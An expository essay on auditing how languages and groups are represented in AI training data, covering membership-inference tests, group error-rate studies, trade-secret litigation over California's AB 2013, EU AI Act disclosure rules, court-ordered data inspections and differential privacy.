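GPT-4 restored names from science fiction and fantasy about 14 times as often as names from novels by Black authors. Recognition depends heavily on repetition, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more science fiction and fantasy the training data contained. Among books published before 1928, a book's score correlated at 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from it. *Harry Potter* is widely quoted online, and a model can learn its characters' names from those quotations.

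The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how far repetition can distort a comparison between groups. At a 1% false alarm rate, their test detected 6% of preprints inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times. Suppose the training data includes 1,000 books by each of two communities, with one copy of each book by the first and eight copies of each by the second. At the same detection rates, the auditor would detect 60 books by the first community and 790 by the second. That is about 13 times as many, although the second community has the same number of titles and eight times as much text.

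Isolated passages can mislead too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same passages. It suggests that a model that has memorised little else of a book may have learned those passages from copies elsewhere.

A model can also recognise a group's texts more easily when its training data contains few of them. *Shared Path* (2025) studied 95 languages and found that, after accounting for similarities between languages, those with fewer training tokens tended to be more heavily memorised. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that smaller and rarer groups were more exposed to membership inference in models that classify records. A high recognition rate for a small language might therefore mean the model has memorised the few texts in that language it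 was trained on.

A fairer comparison would match the two communities' texts for genre, length and number of copies online, and include recent texts that the model can't have seen. Suppose the model restores 12% of hidden words in one community's older texts and 2% in its new ones, while the figures for the other community are 7% and 5%. The scores on older texts differ by only 5 points, but subtracting each community's score on new texts leaves 10 points for the first and 2 for the second, so the first community's older texts have left a much stronger trace. The subtraction corrects for differences in how easy the words are to guess, if these affect old and new texts equally, but not for differences in how readily the model memorises each community's writing.

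Suitable new texts may be scarce in a small language. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* found that leading tests fail when the auditor has no representative samples of the kind of content under audit. An alternative that learns from other content identified up to 11 times as many training items, but the paper's motivating example was illegal images, not small languages.

Publishers can prepare better evidence in advance. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) propose making two subtly different versions of each item, publishing one at random and keeping the other secret. If a model has not learned from the published versions, a membership test should favour the published version only half the time. With 100 articles, the chance that it would favour the published version of 65 or more is about 0.2%. A Breton newspaper could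 use this method to show that a developer had trained on its articles.

### Error rates by group: Gender Shades

The other kind of test measures how well a model performs for each group. A well-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

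| System | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, but they examined two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in the other. The companies' data might plausibly have had a similar skew, but the error rates could not establish that.

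In a follow-up published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17.0% for IBM. Microsoft had expanded its training data, which fits the explanation that the original data was skewed. But it had also improved the classifier, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the data.

### How accuracy rises with frequency

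Open corpora allow a more direct comparison. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% for questions with around ten such documents to above 55% for those with around 10,000. People given background text did not show the same pattern, so the rare questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

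This is good evidence that scarce data causes errors, but it also shows why an auditor can't easily use a model's accuracy to estimate how many documents it was trained on. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the same relationship held for another model, a modest gap in performance could reflect a very large gap in data, and an error of 5 points in measuring accuracy would change the estimated number of documents by a factor of about three (10^0.5).

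The relationship across languages is similarly strong and imprecise. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of web share, which leaves 26% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.86²). If the languages' shares typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, estimates based on translation quality would typically be wrong by a factor of about three, even before allowing for the difference between the web and the developer's corpus.

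Large gaps remain on other tasks. *Global PIQA* (2025), which tests practical knowledge in more than 100 language varieties, found that leading models' accuracy differed by up to 37 percentage points between languages, on a test where guessing would score 50%. *WorldBench* (2024) asked 20 models for national statistics and found error rates about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. WorldBench's gap would point to a shortage of text about a region, while Global PIQA's could also reflect a shortage of text in the language of the question.

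### Skewed images and skewed captions

If an image generator draws nearly all mechanics as men, an auditor might infer that its training images contained few female mechanics. Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar tested this kind of inference in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) by comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in various occupations with training images whose captions named those occupations. At first, the model appeared to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its data considerably.

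Much of the exaggeration arose because the training captions often stated a person's gender, while the prompts gave only the occupation. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the output with training images whose captions were more like the prompts, the apparent exaggeration shrank drastically.

Suppose 100 training images show mechanics, 20 of them women, and 15 of the women are captioned "female mechanic". The other 85 images are captioned simply "mechanic", and only five of those show women. A model that reproduced this pattern perfectly would draw women about 6% of the time when asked for a mechanic. An auditor who treated the output as a direct measure of the data would report that about 6% of the mechanics in it were women, when the true share is 20%.

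### From a performance gap to a data gap

An auditor who finds that a model performs worse for one group has to consider explanations besides a shortage of data. The table lists the main ones, each with a check that could help rule it out.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The group's questions are harder | Compare the accuracy of knowledgeable people on both sets |
| The tokenizer splits the group's language into more pieces | Compare models that share a tokenizer, or ask about the group in English |
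| The model's design or size suits some tasks better | Train models of the same design on different mixtures |
| Later training favours some languages or suppresses some subjects | Compare the model before and after that training, if both versions are available |
| The test has bad translations or wrong answers | Have native speakers check it, or write questions directly in each language |

The income-prediction experiments by Juarez and colleagues showed that the first explanation is a serious one. The tokenizer is sometimes easier to rule out. GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models share one, so if a language gap narrowed between them, a change of tokenizer couldn't explain it.

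Asking the same questions in two languages helps to distinguish a shortage of text in a language from a shortage of text about a group. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about France and 75% of questions about Kenya in English, and 80% and 65% in Swahili. Accuracy is 10 points lower in Swahili for both countries, which suggests a problem with the language. It is also 15 points lower for Kenya than for France in both languages, so the model probably knows less about Kenya, unless the questions about it are harder. Adding Swahili text about France would do little to close the gap between the countries.

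The auditor could then match the questions by how many pages in Common Crawl mention each fact. If the model does equally well on Kenyan and French facts with similar page counts, the original gap probably arose because the web has less text about Kenya. If the model still does worse on the Kenyan facts, and the checks in the table have ruled out the other explanations, the developer's filtering or choice of sources is the more likely cause.

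## Trade secrecy as a reason for refusing access

A developer could answer most of these questions by publishing the share of its training data in each language and about each country. Developers who refuse often call this information a trade secret. They don't have to prove that it is one to turn down a researcher, because a private company has no general duty to answer questions about its data. The legal definition matters when a law or a court requires a company to disclose the information, or when someone takes it without permission.

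### What makes information a trade secret

Under US federal and California law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value for that reason, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets almost identical tests. Public material can qualify under either system if someone has combined it in a way that others don't know. The directive covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, and *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a US ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. This matters for training data because it consists largely of public web pages.

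The table applies the tests to three things an auditor might ask for.

| | Secret? | Valuable because it is secret? | Reasonable protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw data | Usually, as a cleaned collection, even if most of the pages are public | Yes, since a rival could train a model on it | Usually, through access controls and confidentiality agreements |
| The list of sources | Partly, since website owners can see which crawlers visit them | Yes for unusual sources, hardly for Common Crawl or Wikipedia | Usually, unless the developer has published the list, as Meta did for Llama 1 |
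| "2% Hindi" | Usually, though outsiders may be able to estimate it | Doubtful | Usually, unless the developer has published the figure |

A bare percentage is most likely to fail the test of value. If a developer disclosed that 2% of its training text was in Hindi, an auditor could divide this by Hindi's 3.77% share of web pages to get a representation ratio of 0.53. A rival would learn roughly how much Hindi the developer thought worth including, but not where to find it or how to clean it. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that general facts are harder to protect than recipes or manufacturing instructions because they reveal less.

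A developer would have a stronger claim to trade secrecy for a complete table showing each language's and subject's share of the training data than for rounded figures, because the table would summarise the results of many expensive experiments. The same kind of information could therefore be a trade secret in detailed form but not when rounded.

### What xAI claimed in X.AI v. Bonta

The main US test of these ideas is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI published a limited summary the next day and said it revealed no secrets. In January, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. It made three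 constitutional claims.

xAI's most important argument for auditors is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. In its motion, xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gave the example of legal data, where many developers might use the courts' own websites and one that also used a less obvious source could gain an advantage. xAI argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire any they lacked.

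xAI also described its decisions about the "best mixture" of public and non-public data, and about the balance of text, images and audio, as extremely valuable to competitors. This comes close to claiming that proportions themselves are secret. But AB 2013 does not ask for them. As Hattingh points out, a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new method of filtering.

xAI argued the property claim in two ways. A "per se" taking is an outright appropriation, as when a government builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knew of no case in which anyone had won such a claim over trade secrets. A regulatory taking is a rule that interferes so heavily with property that the owner deserves compensation. To decide whether one has occurred, courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to be free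 of it.

Timing is probably xAI's best argument. AB 2013 covers models released since the start of 2022, but California enacted it only in September 2024. xAI began developing its models in 2023, so it could not have considered the law when it chose data for the first version of Grok. Sokhansanj agrees that the retroactive scope could strengthen the claim. Hattingh counters that states have long required disclosures about products, from pesticides to cookware, and that no company could have relied on a tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, because no such tradition existed.

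xAI's second claim was that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It asked for strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. It also argued that California was indirectly trying to influence the views its models express by targeting the data behind them.

Finally, xAI called the law unconstitutionally vague. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports the complaint's argument that a developer could not tell whether naming "the Internet" as a source would be enough, or whether it had to list particular court websites and libraries.

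### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims.

The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026*, but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading". A company that claims a trade secret has to identify it precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, though it could still offer such evidence later. The ruling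 therefore leaves open whether the composition of a dataset can be a trade secret.

The free-speech claim was harder to decide. AB 2013 requires companies to address the public directly, and under recent appeal-court precedent such a law faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. The judge thought AB 2013 probably does regulate commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between products. The excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) give the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. The same reasoning would apply to a Hindi speaker who wants to know how much Hindi the training data included.

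The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. He considered a more lenient test for purely factual disclosures, but noted that the Supreme Court has made limited use of it outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

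He also rejected the argument about influencing models' views. The phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the law does not regulate what models produce. A law that required figures for each ethnic or religious group would probably face a stronger version of this objection, because a company could argue that the state had singled out a politically disputed subject.

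On vagueness, the judge thought the law's list of 12 topics probably gave developers enough guidance. xAI had called the term "dataset" unclear, but The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the judge's remark that the company used it with ease throughout its complaint.

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not endorse the law's constitutionality. At a full trial, California would have to justify the law with evidence. That could be difficult, because the judge suggested the evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. If California demands less detail, xAI's claim that it would lose a trade secret becomes weaker, but it also becomes harder for the state to show that the public gains much.

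### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the written arguments. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish, and that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases and limitations might come from.

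The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

Several outside groups have supported California. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief arguing that undisclosed training data can conceal "representational bias" and other problems, which nobody can assess reliably from a model's outputs alone. The experiments with generated text support that claim, especially for small categories. But a summary that satisfied AB 2013 would seldom reveal a representation gap either.

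The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from 28 scholars and groups and LASST, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, compares the summaries required by AB 2013 to the ingredient label on food. The comparison overstates what the summaries show about representation, because American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, while the law doesn't require developers to list their sources in any order.

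The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but its choice of legal test could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to disclose how they manage AI risks. Any future law that required developers to publish the share of each language in their training data would have to pass the same test. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other transparency laws.

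### How the EU balances disclosure and secrecy

In Recital 107 of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, EU lawmakers asked for a summary of training data that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes due account of trade secrets and confidential business information. They suggested that developers list their main data collections and describe the other sources in words.

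In line with recital 107, the European Commission's template covers the names of large public datasets but not the exact mix of training data. One reason is that the recital is meant to help people with "legitimate interests", and copyright holders are the only such people it mentions. A novelist checking whether a developer copied her books needs the names of sources and would learn almost nothing from percentages. An auditor of representation would often find the percentages more useful.

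The 2016 trade secrets directive allows EU and national laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest, including trade secrets. The EU could therefore have asked for each language's share of the training data without changing the directive. The form doesn't require those shares, so developers can leave them out without showing that any particular figure is a secret.

### How strong is the case for secrecy?

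Finding a good data mixture is expensive because developers train many models on different mixtures and compare the results. A rival that knew the final proportions could skip some of that work. A company may also struggle to obtain compensation after a leak. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees. Rivals may still copy each other, and a company that cannot rely on the courts has more reason to guard its information closely.

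Developers may also have to protect other people's information. A publisher that licenses its archive can require the developer to keep the terms, or even the deal's existence, secret. Conversations with users contain personal information that the developer should not release. These are strong reasons to withhold raw data and sometimes the names of suppliers, but they hardly apply to percentages such as "2% Hindi", which identify no publisher or user. The privacy argument is stronger for very small groups, because a detailed breakdown might identify a single website or community.

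Rivals can also infer part of a mixture without the developer's help, for example from a published tokenizer, and a leading laboratory could afford comparison models that auditors can't. US trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain information. This only partly weakens the case for secrecy, because the existing methods are inaccurate for small shares and a rival would still learn something new from an exact figure. If outsiders could already measure the shares reliably, auditors wouldn't need the developer to publish them.

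Auditors and rivals mostly want different figures. Few companies would change their plans on learning that Breton made up 0.001% of a competitor's data, but an auditor could use that figure to answer a question that no outside method can. Hindi's share is more sensitive because its hundreds of millions of speakers are potential customers. The proportions of code and mathematics are probably more sensitive still, since they affect abilities that every developer competes on. A company could publish rounded language shares and keep the other proportions secret.

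The developers of Llama 2 and the first Falcon models set some precedent by publishing the language shares of their training data. But they also gave away the models, so they may have had less to lose than a company that sells access to a secret one.

Secrecy also protects developers from copyright claims, because authors cannot easily sue over copying they don't know about. Even in court, the facts can be hard to establish. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in a copyright case in which Meta had disclosed the use of only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

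A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits may still have a valid trade-secret claim, since a list of sources can be valuable to both rivals and copyright holders. But the wish to avoid lawsuits gives developers a reason to claim trade secrecy too broadly. It is also a poor reason to withhold the share of training data in each language, since those figures would rarely help an author prove that a company had copied a particular book.

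### Risks for people who test models from outside

Auditors who can't get the data have to query the model, and the developer controls that access too. Estimating the training mixture from generated text takes thousands of automated queries, often with an almost empty prompt. A company's security staff can mistake this for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. Terms of service commonly forbid automated extraction and reverse engineering. A company that suspects a breach can close the auditor's account, which may end the study and prevent anyone on the team from repeating it.

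Lawsuits are less likely than bans but more frightening. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's analysis, discusses a case in which a bot collected insurance quotes from a public website. The appeal court said that collecting more quotes than any human practicably could might be an improper way to obtain a trade secret, and the firm expects that a court could apply this to distillation. An auditor is in a better position, because a few thousand texts would not reproduce the model and the auditor publishes only statistics. However, the court's reasoning depended on the scale of collection, so good intentions might not be a complete defence.

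Researchers can face years of litigation even if they win. The social network X sued two nonprofits over the scraping of tweets for research on hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's attempt to revive its claims, and that one doubted whether the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The judges' doubts are reassuring for auditors, but a small university team might still abandon a project to avoid the legal costs.

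Auditors also face technical obstacles. Most commercial services hide the token probabilities that membership tests need, and they have both security and commercial reasons to do so. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of output to recover the weights of one layer in each of two small OpenAI models.

Companies can also change a model without telling its users. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and found that accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51%. An auditor who tested Hindi in March and English in June could mistake such a change for a difference in performance between the languages. Testing both languages in the same session avoids this problem. Asking the same questions at the start and end of a study can reveal a change, though not its cause.

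### Proposals for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue these researchers. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

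Existing protections for outside researchers focus on security work. Several developers promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws, and since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Estimating how much Hindi a model was trained on may not count as security research, and the department's policy doesn't prevent a company from suing.

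Researchers also sought an exemption from the US law against bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. That leaves the problem largely to contracts and company policy, since neither the EU's AI Act nor AB 2013 gives outside testers a general safe harbour. If developers adopted the proposal in full, auditors could run the existing tests with less fear, but they would still have no right to see token probabilities or the training data.

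## Inspection and proof without releasing the data

Developers can let outsiders examine training data without publishing it. Judges sometimes order inspections under confidentiality rules, regulators can demand files, and a developer can agree to run an auditor's code. Cryptographers have also found ways to answer questions about a dataset without showing it to the person asking.

These routes could replace an outsider's estimate with a count. The table compares them on three things that determine whether the count would help someone auditing representation.

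| Route | Is this the data actually used? | Who chooses the categories? | May the auditor publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered inspection | Lawyers can question witnesses under oath, but deleted data is gone | The parties, within their dispute | Rarely |
| Demand by a regulator | The developer risks a fine for a false answer | The regulator | Only the regulator, and not trade secrets |
| Approved code on the developer's servers | The auditor has to trust the developer | The auditor proposes, the developer can refuse | Whatever the developer releases |
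| Counts with added noise | The noise proves nothing about this | Whoever has permission to ask | Usually |
| Technical proof of a share | Yes, but only for small models so far | Both sides, in advance | Usually, as a pass or fail |
| Searchable fingerprint of the corpus | The auditor has to trust the developer | The auditor, by choosing texts to look up | Yes |

### Searching OpenAI's data under a court order

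In a US lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other. Copyright holders have used this power to search training data that researchers cannot obtain. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. In July 2026 these plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct during the search. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describes the inspection in detail, but its claims are allegations rather than findings.

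At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its datasets efficiently. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where they could search the data themselves on laptops. Lawyers and experts flew across the country to work there. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

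In November 2024, the publishers lost programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines OpenAI had provided, as Yadav (2024) reports in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. The two sides disagree about the cause. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches.

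The publishers now allege that OpenAI could search its training data all along and had already looked for their articles. The public version of their motion blacks out most of the testimony behind this claim. OpenAI has accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and says it has put hundreds of hours and millions of dollars into gathering evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

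Despite its difficulties, the search produced a figure that no outside test could match. PPC Land, citing OpenAI's court brief, reports that the publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works and that their experts believe OpenAI used 6.3 million of these, or about 58%, in training. Dataset usage inference estimates the same kind of fraction from a model's behaviour, but with errors of several percentage points even in favourable tests.

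The 58% is a share of the publishers' archives, not of OpenAI's corpus. If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens, all 6.3 million would total 6.3 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of a corpus of 10 trillion. The publishers needed to find their own articles, so they had little reason to count text in Hindi or about Kenya.

The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) sets rules for inspecting data that Microsoft supplied from later stages of training. Inspectors work on a secured computer in a room Microsoft chooses. They can request their own software and, with notice, leave programs running around the clock. They may not copy any training data into their notes, but they may record statistics such as the number of hits. An inspector could therefore estimate each language's share by running a language identifier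 on a random sample.

But the inspector could not publish the estimate. The protocol marks all notes about the data as "attorneys' eyes only", so even the publishers' journalists can't read them. Lawyers can ask for printouts of limited portions for court filings, but they normally black out confidential passages before a filing becomes public. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which it asks to win without a trial, is public only in redacted form. The judge had not ruled on that request by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

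Inspectors also can't search data that has been deleted. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their communications about training datasets the company had deleted, Law360 reported. A court can punish a party for destroying evidence or make witnesses testify about what a dataset contained, but neither would let an auditor measure a language's share of that dataset.

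Most people who suspect a representation gap could not get this kind of inspection, because they would first need a lawsuit in which the make-up of the data mattered. A discrimination claim over a hiring tool might qualify, but a complaint that a chatbot writes poor Breton probably would not.

### What EU authorities may demand

EU regulators can inspect training data without a lawsuit. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to use training data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

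This rule largely settles which reference distribution to use. The data for a tool that ranks job applicants in Belgium should be compared with the people who apply for jobs there, not with the web. But the Act sets no minimum ratio, so a developer and a regulator could agree on all the counts and still disagree about whether the data was representative enough.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

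National authorities that supervise high-risk systems will be able to demand full access, including remote access, to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need it for their work. An authority could then choose its own categories and count the examples in each. The scope of this power is less clear when a company builds its hiring tool on someone else's language model. The company can hand over its fine-tuning data, but it has probably never seen the pretraining corpus.

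For general-purpose models, the European Commission's AI Office can demand technical documentation, which must describe where the data came from, its main characteristics and the developer's methods for detecting bias. The office can also request further information it needs to check a developer's compliance with the Act, and it can evaluate the model. The Act does not give the office the same explicit right to the datasets, but a request for the share of each language in the data could fall under "further information" if the office were checking a public summary.

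The office can fine developers for giving it incorrect or misleading information, but the public might not see what developers disclose, because EU authorities must protect trade secrets. An official who learned that 0.001% of a model's training data was in Breton might be able to publish only a conclusion, such as that the summary was inaccurate.

### Running an auditor's code on a private dataset

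A developer can also cooperate voluntarily. In the project described in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an outside evaluator examined a non-public training set without being able to read it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, hosted the data and played the part of the developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, supplied a program called PySyft. The evaluation had six steps:

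1. The evaluator downloaded mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote code to answer a question about the real data.
3. The evaluator tested the code on the mock data.
4. The evaluator submitted the code to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
5. The approved code ran on the real data, on EleutherAI's side.
6. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary.

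The dataset contained more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, and some came from a collection that the UK's AI Safety Institute had provided, which had a lot of material on biological agents. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The search gave a document a high score if it used the search term often and few other documents used it.

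| Search term | Documents returned | Proportion of these that were relevant | Proportion of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |

EleutherAI only wanted to know whether the material was present, but the same results show how wrong a simple count would have been. For "RSV", the correction used for open corpora reduces the share from 0.03% to 0.0055% (0.03% × 0.11 ÷ 0.60), less than a fifth of the original figure. For "subtilis", the two kinds of error cancel out, so the share needs no correction.

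The evaluator could calculate these error rates only because someone already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, nobody would have labelled the developer's corpus in advance. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release a few sample documents for the auditor to read. An auditor who wanted to measure how much of the corpus is in Swahili would need such a sample, or the developer's permission for a Swahili speaker to check the labels on site.

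Little appears to have leaked, since the evaluator received a summary but none of the roughly 60 flagged documents. But EleutherAI did not measure what a determined evaluator could have inferred by combining many approved queries, and it was not a company with a commercial secret to protect. The project therefore shows that the software works, but not that a leading developer would approve an awkward question.

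It also does not let an evaluator verify that the code ran as written and on the dataset the developer promised, a problem EleutherAI lists as future work. A developer could load a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on, and the auditor could not tell.

Governments have long offered researchers similar access. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes US research centres where approved researchers write code on secure computers. An employee reviews the code, runs it and later sends them the results. Such centres can work because the government wants the research done and has no product to defend, whereas a developer has more to lose and can refuse access.

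### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders now work inside the leading companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

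The reported terms don't make clear whether either arrangement covers pretraining data. Employee-level access might include it, but employees can't necessarily see everything, and each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope. The assessors also specialise in model safety, not in whose text the data contains. If an assessor did learn what share of the text is in Hindi, the company might consider that figure confidential.

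### Adding noise to protect individual records

An auditor allowed to ask several questions can combine the answers to learn more than the developer intended. Suppose the developer approves a count of all Breton documents and then a count of Breton documents from every website except one. The difference between the counts shows how many Breton documents the developer took from that site, even though neither count identifies anyone.

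Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that, for any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible answers,

probability of an answer in the set with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The privacy parameter ε controls the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is 1.105, so including a particular document makes any answer at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the answer can therefore learn almost nothing about whether that document was in the data.

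For a simple count, a standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. If 1,000 records in a million match the auditor's query and ε is 0.1, the typical noise is about 14 records, or 1.4% of the count. The auditor would see a share of about 0.1%, give or take 0.0014 percentage points. That is precise enough for most questions about under-representation, and much more precise than an estimate from reading a sample of reasonable size.

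The noise stays the same size however large the corpus is. In a corpus of a billion documents, a language with a 0.001% share has 10,000 documents, and noise of 14 would change the count by 0.14%. The same noise would matter for a category with 20 documents, where the released figure could easily be zero.

Each further answer weakens the privacy protection. If an auditor asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers, the typical noise falls from 14 to 1.4. The values of ε add up, so a developer has to set a limit on the total and stop answering when the auditor reaches it. A table that counts documents by main language can use no more of that total than a single count, because each document has only one main language and adding or removing it changes only one entry.

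Protecting a contributor is harder than protecting a document. To hide whether the corpus included a website with up to 5,000 pages, the developer would have to add 5,000 times as much noise as for a single document. The noise would typically be about 70,000 records, which would obscure a count of 1,000. The developer could instead count only a few pages from each site, but this would understate languages whose text comes mostly from a few large sites, as is often the case for small languages.

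Differential privacy protects the individual records behind a statistic so that people can publish the statistic, which means a rival who reads that the share is 0.1% learns as much as the auditor does. To hide whether the share was 0.1% or 0.2%, the developer would need to add noise of around 1,000 records, and then the auditor couldn't tell either. The method therefore works well when the worry is that a detailed breakdown might expose a person, but it doesn't help a developer who claims that the breakdown is a trade secret.

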